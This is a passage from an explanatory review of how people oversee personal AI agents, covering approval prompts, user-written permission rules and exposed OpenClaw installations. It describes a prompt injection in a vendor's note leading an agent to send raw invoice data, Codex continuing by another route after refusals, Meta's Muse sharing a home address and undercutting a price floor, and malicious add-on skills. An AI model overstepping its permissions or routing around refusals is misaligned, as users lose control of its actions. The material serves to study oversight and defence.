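In 31 of the 290 reports, the user did get a prompt but couldn't tell from it what would happen. Six of these also involved automatic approval. Zhong and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. A user asked it to replace one word in one file. Codex displayed a script with several commands chained together, full of brackets and quotation marks, and a prompt to approve running it. The prompt had no plain description of the change the script would make, but it included an option to stop asking about the editing command in future.

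Short prompts can be just as hard to understand. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine to a programmer, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent systems, found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. More informative displays, such as a before-and-after view of a changed file, mostly appear with other kinds of approval.

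Sometimes a clear description of the next action isn't enough for the user to catch the danger, because it lies in the earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send only the summary totals to the auditor. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file named report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user knows the auditor and expected a report, so approving the request seems reasonable.

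To test how much the display matters, Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt and gave each volunteer 12 requests, half of them malicious.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
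| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Habit can explain little of the 55%, because half of the requests were malicious and nobody saw a long run of harmless ones. The volunteers approved so many unsafe requests mainly because the short description left out what they needed to know. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The further gain from arranging those facts around the consequence could be chance, since each group had only 20 people.

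A user who spent 33 seconds reading about each action would need nearly three hours a day to check a busy agent's 300 actions. Participants also rated the fuller displays as much more demanding than the short description. Adding more information to every prompt may help users understand each one but also give them more reason to stop reading.

People were already overlooking approval requests before AI agents existed. In 2011, anyone installing an Android app saw a list of what the app could access on their phone, and had to accept all of it or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 more in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during a given installation, and 42% of the laboratory group didn't know that the lists existed. Only 3% of the online group could answer all three questions about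 what particular permissions meant. Still, a fifth of the laboratory group could describe in detail a time when they had cancelled an installation because of its permissions.

The testers who approved the planted commands most likely had not read the prompt carefully. The commands were clearly dangerous and the testers could read code, so missing information is a poor explanation for Anthropic's result.

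### Pressure to finish

An approval prompt interrupts a user who wants something done. Approving ends the interruption, while refusing stalls the task and leaves the user to work out what to do instead. The user never sees the benefit of refusing, because it is a harm that doesn't happen.

One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said that having to click "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster. Another, describing a deadline three hours away, said, "I'm not going to read anything." This person knew how to review the agent's work and chose not to, so clearer approval requests or being less tired would not have helped much.

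The testers in Anthropic's study were also working on a task, and they presumably thought the vendor was paying them to finish it. People at home have fewer deadlines, but a prompt can reach them while they are cooking or driving. Pressure is probably the easiest of these problems to relieve in a household, because most errands could wait until the evening.

Even when a person refuses an action, the refusal may not prevent what they objected to, because agents are often designed to try another way when one is blocked. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex while fixing a software bug. After a while, Codex stopped requesting approval and continued by another route, and he couldn't tell whether the new route respected his refusals. Salerno and colleagues want tools to let people reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Until tools allow this, a catch rate that counts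 every refusal as a success will be somewhat too high.

### The warnings that people do heed

Browser users heeded most warnings about malicious software and phishing in a field study by Akhawe and Felt, although security researchers had long assumed that users ignore warnings. In the spring and early summer of 2013, Akhawe and Felt recorded how Chrome and Firefox users responded to more than 25 million security warnings. Firefox users clicked through 7.2% of malicious software warnings and 9.1% of phishing warnings, while Chrome users clicked through 23.2% and 18.0%.

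Nearly all of these browser warnings were correct, so the share of people who turned back is close to a true catch rate. It runs from 77% to 93%, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's test of approval prompts. The best display tested by Hossain and colleagues came close, at 76%, but half of the requests in that study were malicious. An overall approval rate doesn't show how often people catch dangerous actions, because the right answer to an approval prompt is almost always to go ahead.

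Results were much worse for warnings about a website's security certificate, which proves the site's identity. These warnings often come from a badly configured server rather than an attack. Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of them. The most common type of certificate error had the highest rate, 81.8%, and people also dismissed it fastest, half of them in under two seconds. Firefox users clicked through 33.0% of certificate warnings overall, partly because Firefox saved the exceptions they made and didn't repeat the warning for the same site.

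*Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes how Google then redesigned Chrome's certificate warning. The designers cut the text to a single sentence that a twelve-year-old could read, made the safe choice a bright blue button, and hid the unsafe one behind a link marked "Advanced". The share of people who heeded the warning rose from 37% to 62%. But surveys showed that the redesign did little to improve understanding, and most people still didn't know what the warning meant.

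Varying the appearance of warnings also helps. In the three-week experiment by Vance and colleagues, some people got warnings that kept changing, for example by turning red, jiggling or growing on the screen. They too became less attentive, but far more slowly, and most were still heeding the warnings at the end.

Only some of this applies to agents. Changing how approval prompts look could also slow habituation to them. But Chrome's designers could push people towards the safe answer because people rarely lose much by leaving a suspicious website. If an agent's designers pushed people to refuse 300 prompts a day, the agent would hardly get anything done. Browser warnings also work largely because they are rare and usually right. An agent could likewise ask rarely, and only about actions that have a real chance of being wrong. Li and colleagues found that warnings worked best when they interrupted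 people and took little effort to check, and both are much easier to arrange for ten prompts a month than for 300 a day.

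## Do standing rules, better prompts or training make a non-expert a better overseer?

If an agent is to ask only rarely, someone has to decide beforehand what it may do without asking. The user could do this by writing a few standing rules once, which could replace hundreds of prompts that arrive while they are busy. Ting Yan tested this idea on people who don't work in software, in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The people who wrote rules stopped less overreach than those who answered every prompt.

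### One scripted day, three ways to supervise it

Yan recruited US adults in early August 2026 through UserTesting, a service that pays people to try out products, and excluded software industry workers. The analysis covers 113 people, who each earned $10 for about 11 minutes' work. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. It handled the user's inbox and calendar in the morning, a trip to the airport in the afternoon, and remaining tasks in the evening. Eleven actions served the user's goals, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. The scenario had no attacker, and the assistant overreached by trying to be too helpful.

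One group approved or refused every action. A second group had an automated reviewer, a model that let eight of the actions through and left the user to decide on the other 10, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group set four rules before the day began, for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each, they chose whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never do it. Five actions that fit none of these categories, such as adding the trip to the calendar, ran without asking. Everyone saw the same plain descriptions of the actions, with the amount, recipient or data involved.

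| | Approved every action | Automated review, doubtful actions to the user | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action, and 14.5 points less than automated review. They let through about 1.4 and 1.0 more unrequested actions per person, respectively. Nearly all the required actions went ahead in every group, so the people who blocked more overreach didn't do it by refusing everything.

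The test that produced the 59.6% has little in common with the one in which Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Yan's participants knew that supervising was their whole job, saw at most 18 prompts, and more than a third of the actions they reviewed involved overreach. They had no time to form a habit, and no long run of harmless requests made them less careful. The comparison between the three groups is more informative than any of the three percentages.

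### Why the rules did worse

Of the 140 rules that people wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and only 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories, which amounts to having no rules, except for the five actions that ran anyway.

So users still had to decide on most of the unrequested actions themselves. Across the group there were 245 chances to block one. The "never" rules stopped 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The remaining 199 produced a prompt, and people approved 133 of those, or two thirds. Where people had to approve every action, they approved only 40% of the same kinds of request.

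| Unrequested action | Approved when every action needed approval | Approved after automated review | Approved after an "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
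| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The rule-writers really did say yes more often. Cautious people wrote "never" rules and so saw fewer prompts, which left more of the prompts to easy-going people, but this doesn't explain the result because the 39.6% in the first table already includes every automatic block. Even if the 15 automatically allowed actions had been refused too, the group would have blocked only 46%. Yan can't say why. Perhaps the rule-writers felt that they had already done the careful part by writing a rule. Perhaps they took a prompt triggered by their own rule as a sign that the system was working, and so approved the action. The experiment can't separate these guesses from each other or from chance differences between the groups.

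Some of the approvals are hard to call mistakes. Yan counts an action as overreach if the task didn't require it, but a traveller who sees a $12 insurance offer may simply want the insurance. Hardly anyone objected to the phone call. Other approvals contradicted what the same people had said minutes earlier, when everyone answered questions before the simulated day about how they wanted an assistant to behave. In 56 cases, a person had said "never" to a kind of unrequested action and then got a prompt for one because of their own "ask" rule. They approved the action in 24 of those cases.

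Choosing "ask" was often reasonable, because the categories were so broad. A rule against deleting protects the old timesheet but also stops the assistant from clearing out an obvious duplicate. The six "never" rules that people wrote for spending, sending and deleting blocked 11 actions that the user had asked for. None of the day's tasks required private information, so "never" would have had no downside there, yet 23 of the 35 people still chose "ask", although they couldn't have known this in advance. In 22 cases, someone had given the same firm answer, "allow" twice or "never" twice, to both opening questions about a category, but only half of those answers became the matching rule. People seem to know what they want in a given case but still hesitate to make it a rule.

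The study has several weaknesses. The money and messages were imaginary, and the task lasted only minutes. When the group of rule-writers turned out small, Yan recruited more people for that group alone, so not everyone in it was randomly assigned. In the original random sample, the rules did even worse, trailing approving everything by 25 points and automated review by 19, but that sample had only 16 rule-writers, compared with 34 and 44 people in the other groups. An even random split would rarely produce such unequal groups. Either the odds of assignment were uneven or more people quit the rules version before finishing, and people who quit may differ from those who finish. After Yan applied a strict correction for multiple comparisons, the gap between rules and automated review was no longer statistically significant, though the gap between rules and approving everything still was.

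The rules did save some attention. Each rule-writer spent about 98 seconds deciding on the prompts and roughly 31 seconds writing the four rules. On a second day like the first, with the rules already written, they would spend about 31% less time than people who approve everything. For the busy agent with 300 consequential actions, that would cut 40 minutes a day to 27 or 28, which is still nearly three times what a user with ten minutes has.

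Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, with no reliable difference between the groups, so this feeling evidently did not indicate how much they had stopped.

### What "always allow" covered

A rule that says "allow" does settle the matter in advance, and it can settle a lot. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes how Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, put a computer keyboard up for sale on Facebook Marketplace in late September 2026 and let Muse, Meta's agent, do the bargaining. Within a day, a buyer he didn't know was standing outside his house late at night. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse had accepted an offer, agreed to a pickup, given out his home address and, when the buyer arrived, sent the buyer a message from Robb's account: "Yep, I'm here!"

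He traced the disclosure to the "always allow" permissions he had granted when he first connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. He had assumed that the agent would check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer, whatever the setting. Meta's description of the product made this easy to assume. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* reports that Meta said at launch that users grant Muse access app by app and that it needs approval before sensitive actions such as sending mail or completing a purchase. Neither example covers giving a buyer an address in a Marketplace chat.

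Robb was asked about an app, but he cared about a stranger learning where he lives, which wasn't mentioned in the setting. "Always allow" on Marketplace covers reading a listing, haggling, closing a deal and handing over an address, which most people would want to treat very differently. Confirming each deal would have taken him very little effort, since a person selling one keyboard accepts one offer.

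Muse also seemed to tell a buyer of another item that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, which Meta acknowledged was an error. A minimum price given as an instruction works only if the agent keeps it in memory and applies it correctly each time, whereas a price floor in the selling software would hold even if the agent forgot or misapplied the instruction.

This is one man's experience, so it can't show how often such permissions go wrong. Robb is also more comfortable with new gadgets than most Muse users. He later disconnected the agent from most of his apps, but that only limits what happens afterward. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Grantham-Philips that there is "no taking back" data an agent has already seen.

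Sometimes the user and the company disagree about whether the user gave permission. Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.*, reported that Muse had watched notifications on his Mac, including private messages, without his permission. A Meta spokesman replied that the feature is opt-in and that users have to enable two separate settings, but Aten says he enabled neither.

### Programmers write broad rules too

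Better technical knowledge doesn't seem to produce narrower rules. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule by hand that lets the agent run some shell commands without asking. Five per cent allow any command. Another 43% have rules that Anthropic considers essentially equivalent, such as allowing anything that runs through Python, a programming language. Someone who writes such a rule probably just wants to stop being asked about harmless scripts, but the agent can write a new script that deletes a folder, and the same rule lets it run.

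Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all these users or only of those who wrote rules. On the more cautious reading, about a quarter of users have given the agent almost unrestricted freedom to act. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

These programmers work with code every day and had a good reason to set broad rules, since each one removes a stream of prompts that they would nearly always approve. Yan's participants chose "ask", which left each decision for later, whereas the programmers decided in advance, mostly in the agent's favour. The difference may be due to experience with prompts, because hundreds a week are much more of a nuisance than 18 in a few minutes. If so, a household user who starts with "ask" everywhere could drift towards "always allow" within months, though nobody has followed such users for long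 enough to know.

Anthropic has in effect judged users' very broad rules too dangerous to follow. Claude Code's auto mode now ignores them while it is running, so that its reviewer still sees the commands they cover.

### What researchers and companies offer instead

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that let individual users set permissions for an agent, and finds three recurring aims. One is to spare the user effort, for example by accepting rules in ordinary language. Another is to state the rules unambiguously. The third is to enforce them with something more predictable than a language model, such as ordinary program code. All 21 systems pursue at least one of these aims, but none fully achieves all three.

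A non-expert needs rules that are both precise and easy to write. Rules in a special notation are no use to someone who can't write them, and a language model can misinterpret rules in plain English. Yan measured this kind of error in a separate test without human participants. A model sorted agents' tools into categories from their names and descriptions, and Yan then applied a simulated "never" rule to each category. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped. Sending the model's uncertain cases to the user cut that to 11% but added needless prompts. Yan had deliberately filled the test set with ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the failure rate may be lower on everyday ones, but it could be higher if someone wrote misleading descriptions to fool the model, which the test didn't try.

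Users also need to be able to change their minds, but only six of the 21 proposals clearly let them revise or revoke a permission. Commercial products do better on this point and worse on most others. Michael and Roesner tried five of them in May and June 2026: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, ChatGPT's agent mode, Claude Cowork (an agent for desktop work) and Codex. They mostly found that users had to choose between frequent prompts and a model that decides for them without showing how. ChatGPT's chat mode prompted users about every action that had a permission attached, and they found no way to grant approval in advance. Its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, offered no permission settings.

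With its "Needs approval" setting switched on, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, and explained afterwards that it had inferred permission from the request. An unsent draft does no harm, and most people would be glad not to be asked about one. But users who wanted to be asked every time had no way to ensure it, because the only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked". In Claude Cowork, Michael and Roesner found no way inside the app to withdraw access to a folder after granting it. Companies change these products often, so some of these details may already be out of date. The researchers didn't test Muse, dots or Google's agent.

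If people won't write rules, software could predict their choices. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people which of their data an assistant should be allowed to share in a range of situations, from health to entertainment. They then built a system that predicts a person's answers from their earlier decisions and those of similar people, and it was right 85.1% of the time. Without any history for the person, its accuracy was 66.9%, and a history of one to four requests improved that by 10.8%. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the system gave only high-confidence answers, but this left some decisions unmade.

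Those figures are good given how little information the system has about the user, but not good enough for it to run unattended. At 85.1% accuracy, an agent that made 300 such decisions a day would get about 45 wrong. Some of those errors would only withhold data that the user was happy to share, so fewer would be harmful. The system also covers only access to data, not decisions such as whether to delete a file or accept an offer for a keyboard.

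The target is also flawed, because the system counts as right when it matches what the user would have answered, and users often answer badly. Wu and colleagues found that people often grant too much or too little. Yan's participants said "never" before the day began and "yes" when the prompt arrived, and a system that learns from them has to pick one. The earlier answer is probably the better guide to what a person wants on reflection, while the later one takes in details of the case. I expect a sensible design would use predictions to choose which questions to ask, and ask them at a calm moment, rather than use predictions to grant anything irreversible.

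### Prompts that show the consequence

Some of the remaining prompts could be clearer. In the test by Hossain and colleagues, a prompt that explained the consequence of the whole workflow more than halved unsafe approvals. It quotes the user's original restriction and gives the exact file and recipient, taken from a recorder that doesn't rely on the agent's own account. Just above the buttons, one statement connects the pending action to the earlier steps: this attachment came from the raw invoice rows, and approving will send it to the auditor. The user can open the recorded steps behind that statement. The prompt doesn't label the request a violation, so the user decides whether it is one.

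Comprehension rose along with caution, from 57% of questions answered correctly with the short description to 82% with the consequence prompt. People shown a plain log with the same facts answered 77% correctly. When the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps, the two displays each led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30. One sentence may be too short to explain a long chain of steps.

Plain wording alone helps less. Yan's participants presumably understood that the assistant was requesting permission to read their private messages, but the prompts didn't remind them that they had never asked for this. Quoting the original request next to the action, as Hossain and colleagues do, might help users catch overreach as well as hidden instructions, but nobody has tried it on Yan's scenario.

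A consequence prompt also needs software that can work out the consequence. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a user gets no useful warning about the rest. When they let the monitor block actions itself, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The human and automated results come from different tests, so they don't show which is better. Still, if software can already tell that an action breaks the user's restriction, there seems to be little reason to let a tired person approve it.

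### Approving the plan instead of each step

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions, so they seem to engage with what a plan contains. Users see a plan at the start, when they still remember why they asked for the task. The plan describes a goal in terms a non-expert can judge, such as "compare three plumbers and book the cheapest", whereas a prompt halfway through might mention only a web form.

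Plans also take much less time to review. Suppose the busy agent's 300 daily actions belong to 15 tasks of 20 actions each. At 40 seconds a plan, the user could read all 15 in ten minutes.

The weakness of a plan is that it only predicts what the agent will do. None of Yan's seven unrequested actions would have appeared in an honest plan for the day, because the assistant added them along the way. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note also reach the agent after the user has approved the plan. Approval therefore protects the user only if software stops the agent when it departs from the plan. Plans also suit a persistent agent less well than a programmer's tool, because an incoming email can start a task at three in the morning, when the user isn't paying attention. For recurring jobs, the user could approve a plan once and the software could hold every later run to it. The plan would then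 be a kind of standing rule, narrower than "always allow".

Mitchell and colleagues suggest a related form of review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes together. This works for drafts and reorganised folders, which the user can still reject, but not for messages the agent has already sent.

### Slowing the user down

Deliberate friction makes people think before they approve. Mitchell and colleagues list several forms. The user might record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, choose between several options rather than accept or refuse one, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" They draw these ideas from earlier research on decision-making and don't test them on agents.

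The added time depends almost entirely on how often the agent asks. Twenty extra seconds per prompt would add 100 minutes to the user's day at 300 prompts, but less than two minutes at five, which seems reasonable for something like a bank transfer. Adding this delay to every prompt would probably lead people to choose "always allow", and Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike systems designed to make them less reliant on those systems.

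Recording a view beforehand isn't enough by itself. Yan's participants all recorded theirs in questions before the simulated day, but the rule-writers still approved 24 of the 56 actions that went against a "never". The prompts didn't show them their earlier answers, though, and one that read "you said never to this on Monday" might have changed a few of their decisions.

For reversible actions, Yan proposes nearly the opposite, a short countdown after which the action goes ahead unless the user cancels it. This saves a click when somebody is looking at the screen, but most of the time nobody is watching a persistent agent, so the action goes ahead without review.

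### Can people learn to do this better?

No trial has trained household users to supervise an agent, so the nearest evidence is about training people to resist phishing, emails that trick them into giving away passwords or money. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation, who were sent ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. Training shown to people who fell for a simulated attack changed their later failure rate by only about two percentage points. Employees who had recently completed the compulsory annual course did no better than those who had not. Most people spent very little time on the training material.

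Spotting a phishing email is arguably easier than supervising an agent, because the employee can see the message itself and the warning signs are fairly stable. Someone approving an agent's action may see only a summary of a message the agent has read. These employees also had an employer who made them take the course, which a household user does not.

The trial is weaker evidence about training that teaches users to make a few good choices at setup, such as giving the agent read-only access to email or keeping a home address out of a profile it can use. Phishing training requires people to stay alert indefinitely, and alertness fades, whereas setup choices stay in effect even if the user forgets the lesson. The programmers' broad rules are still a reason to doubt that such training would help. Many of the programmers presumably knew what Python can do and wrote the rules anyway, and training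 doesn't make the prompts less annoying.

### Supporting the overseer, and the time it takes

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these measures should be combined. In their view, developers tell users to check an agent's work but provide almost nothing to help them do it. They want developers to take the overseer's mental needs as seriously as the agent's abilities, and to build friction and clearer displays into the product. They also want organisations that use agents to add training, breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice at doing the work by hand.

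They also describe how careless approval could lead to more careless approval. Developers may treat an approval as a sign that the agent did well and train later versions on it. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, later agents will tend to produce more of it, and users will have even less reason to look closely. This is a prediction based on how such training works, and they did not measure it.

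One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The paper's response is that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem, and the response is that explanations can be wrong and users rarely read them closely. Both responses are persuasive, but neither shows that the proposed remedies work, and the paper includes no trial of all the remedies together.

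For a person at home, the more serious objection is time, because courses, exercises and enforced breaks add substantially to the work of using an agent. Much of the package also requires an organisation, since one person can't rotate with a colleague or pass the night shift to somebody else. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who approves an action shouldn't be the one who benefits from it, but at home they are nearly always the same person.

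But several of their proposals would save time. Limits on what the agent may do alone, automatic checks before a prompt appears, and review in batches all reduce the number of decisions. Planted errors would also take little time, since a harmless fake request once a week would take the user a few seconds. After a year, the developer would have about 50 results with known right answers, enough to tell a user who catches most dangerous requests from one who catches almost none. The product could then tighten its settings for users who keep missing the fakes. The fakes would also make dangerous-looking requests more common, which may help people notice real ones. Users would have to agree to this first, since a fake request to empty a savings account could alarm them.

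Even practice by hand needn't take much time. Someone who prepares invoices without the agent for one month a year gives up a twelfth of the time it saves on them. Nobody has measured whether that is enough practice to notice a wrong invoice in the other eleven months.

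## How often are personal agents set up unsafely, and is the user at fault?

Setup choices, including mistakes, stay in effect after the user has forgotten them. Companies that host an agent make most of these choices themselves, so the evidence on mistakes comes mainly from OpenClaw, which people install on their own and anyone can look for with an internet scan. In early 2026 several security firms counted tens of thousands of copies exposed to the internet, and one count passed 135,000. These counts don't show what share of users set the agent up badly. The default settings, which much of the coverage blamed, explain the exposure only for some ways of installing it.

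### What exposure means

OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, takes commands for the agent through a port, a numbered entry point on the computer. If the gateway listens only on the loopback address, nothing outside that computer can connect directly. If it listens on all network interfaces (written 0.0.0.0), any machine that can reach the computer can try to connect. A home router normally blocks connections that begin outside the home, so a laptop with this setting is usually open only to other devices in the house. A rented server often has a public address, in which case the same setting lets anyone on the internet try to connect.

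A gateway that strangers can reach may still keep them out by requiring a token, a long secret that works like a password. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found that most of the exposed copies required one.

An intruder who gets past the token gains whatever access the agent has, according to SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*. If the agent can send the user's email, so can the intruder, and the messages may look like the agent's normal work. The intruder can also copy login tokens and use them to return later. In installations that use Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, these tokens are stored as plain text in a database, according to OpenClaw's *Docker networking, providers, and storage*. Closing the port doesn't cancel a copied token. Modat's *Moltbot Unmasked*, a January 2026 analysis that uses an earlier name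 for OpenClaw, describes public folders containing identity files for Signal, Telegram and WhatsApp that a stranger could use to impersonate the agent.

Evidence on how often intruders did any of this is much scarcer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed copies to earlier breach activity, but that activity could have occurred before OpenClaw was installed on those servers. OECD's *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public incident database, mentions confirmed attacks and data breaches but gives no number.

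### What the scans counted

The scanning firms look for signs of OpenClaw's control panel, such as its web page title or icon. Censys's count grew from about 1,000 to 21,639 in under a week. SecurityScorecard found more than 40,000 copies in its first 24 hours. The larger figure of 135,000 comes from *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026), published three days after SecurityScorecard's research. The number probably came from SecurityScorecard's dashboard, which refreshed every 15 minutes. Some accounts add that the 135,000 were in 82 countries, but a report reposted by HEAL Security lists 42,900 addresses in 82 countries, so those accounts seem to combine figures from two different times.

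Cruz, in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, gives a separate count by the security firm Bitsight. For late March, longform.social cites a figure from Censys, and *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites a much higher one from unspecified "live checks".

| Date in 2026 | Source | Exposed copies |
|---|---|---|
| 26–28 January | Modat | 635 |
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 |
| 27 January–8 February | Cruz | Over 30,000 |
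| 9 February | SecurityScorecard, in Infosecurity Magazine | 40,214, on 28,663 addresses |
| By 12 February | SecurityScorecard, in Constantinescu | Over 135,000 |
| Late March | Unnamed, in *ASTELD* | About 500,000 |
| 31 March | Censys, in longform.social | 63,070 |

The last two figures describe roughly the same week and differ almost eightfold, so the scanners can't have been counting the same thing. The figures of 135,000 and 63,070 come from different firms with different methods. Longform.social treats the difference as a 53% fall in exposure over six weeks, but exposure may have fallen by much less or not at all.

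Estimates of the share of copies that were vulnerable also vary. SecurityScorecard gives 35.4% and Infosecurity Magazine gives 63%. The lower figure matches the 15,200 vulnerable copies and 42,900 addresses that HEAL Security reports.

Even a perfect count of exposed copies wouldn't give the rate of unsafe setups, because the total number of installations is unknown. 63,070 exposed copies would be about 6% of the total if there were a million installations at the end of March, but 32% if there were 200,000.

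The counts are also too high in some ways and too low in others. SecurityScorecard's first total has about 1.4 copies for every address, so some machines either ran several copies or were counted more than once. Some apparent victims are decoys that researchers set up to watch attackers. Modat found one, and *InferD* (2026) describes software for building decoys that look like ordinary exposed AI services. The scans miss other agents because many people connect to theirs through a tunnel run by the internet company Cloudflare, and Censys had no figure for how many do. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), which examines servers that supply agents with tools, notes that scans like these also miss machines behind firewalls and on private networks.

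Modat's analysis is one of the few that give a rate of exposure as well as a count. It found 1,487 machines announcing OpenClaw over a protocol meant for local networks, and 88 of them (6%) had a control panel that outsiders could reach. The rate among ordinary home installations was probably lower, because the sample included only machines that were already leaking something outside their local network.

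A study of reported OpenClaw failures, *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), classifies 35.3% of the weaknesses it found as access problems, the largest category. This figure doesn't measure how often users set up agents unsafely, because it is a share of weaknesses in reports, which people write when something has gone wrong. The category also combines setup errors with overreach by the agent. One user connected the agent to Discord and Telegram and found it sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission.

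The counts in the table date from March 2026 or earlier, and OpenClaw's developers have since changed its defaults, so the table is a poor guide to how many exposed copies exist in December.

### The shipped default or the user's change

SiliconANGLE (2026), reporting SecurityScorecard's research, wrote that OpenClaw listened on all network interfaces by default, as did HEAL Security and Constantinescu. Censys wrote that it listened only locally by default. For an ordinary installation, the project's history supports Censys. OpenClaw's *fix: require gateway auth by default*, a code change from January 2026, shows that the older documentation already gave loopback as the default and that the older code already refused to listen more widely with authentication off. Someone who installed the older version on a laptop and changed nothing had not exposed it to the internet.

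OpenClaw's setup script for Docker uses a different default, making the gateway listen beyond the container so that the user's own browser can reach it. On a rented server, this can put the control panel on the internet without the user choosing to. A firewall may not prevent this, because Docker can route the traffic past ordinary firewall rules. The remedy in OpenClaw's *Network exposure* is ten firewall rules that few non-experts could adapt or check.

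*SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* (2026), an unofficial check of the claims against the code from early February, found the same difference between the two kinds of installation. It rates the claim about the default as "misleading", which is fair for most installations but too generous to the project for Docker ones.

Sometimes a user's change and a software flaw together left the gateway exposed. A user might leave the gateway on loopback and add a forwarding program on the same machine to reach it from elsewhere. The gateway could then treat a stranger's connection as local, and before the January change, local connections needed no token unless the user had set one. Tenable lists both causes: users left control panels without a password, and a flaw in the handling of local connections let outsiders bypass the login.

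The project tightened these defaults quickly. Version 2026.1.8 locked down incoming direct messages, which suggests that earlier versions were more open to strangers, and OpenClaw's *clawdbot 2026.1.8* urges users to update as soon as possible. On January 30, OpenClaw (2026) removed the option to run without authentication. OpenClaw's *Security: default gateway auth bootstrap* later restored that option for people who deliberately select it, and made the gateway create a token if the user hasn't set one. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration — gateway*, the setup prompts now intentionally omit the unprotected option.

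Requiring a token protects the user only if the code checks it correctly. Before version 2026.2.2, the gateway could skip its check on a connecting device if the connection included any token, even an incorrect one, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026). A user who had followed every instruction would still have been vulnerable.

The scans don't separate Docker installations from the rest, so nobody can calculate what share of unsafe setups is the user's fault. *ASTELD* names Docker errors, cloud hosting and deliberate choice as causes but doesn't report how common each was. A user who ran the official Docker script on a rented server made no obvious mistake. It was a mistake to open the port on purpose and remove the password, though even a user who did that may not have known what 0.0.0.0 means.

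### Add-ons from strangers

OpenClaw users can extend the agent with "skills" from a public marketplace called ClawHub. Many skills contain code that can run with the agent's access, so installing one can give a stranger that same access. Fortune (2026) reported that within days, attackers had uploaded 14 fake skills that posed as cryptocurrency trading tools. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, a larger audit of about 2,800 skills found some 340 malicious ones, mostly from one campaign.

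That is about 12% of the skills on offer. The share among installed skills could be lower if a few popular, honest skills account for most installations, or higher if fakes rank high in search results. Either way, a non-expert has little chance of judging the code and has to rely on the description, which the attacker wrote.

In a test release at the end of March, OpenClaw began blocking plugin installations by default when a scan found dangerous code or failed to finish. Users can override the block with the option "dangerously-force-unsafe-install". The block is much better than a written warning, but it protects only against code that the scan recognises.

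### Updates that arrive late

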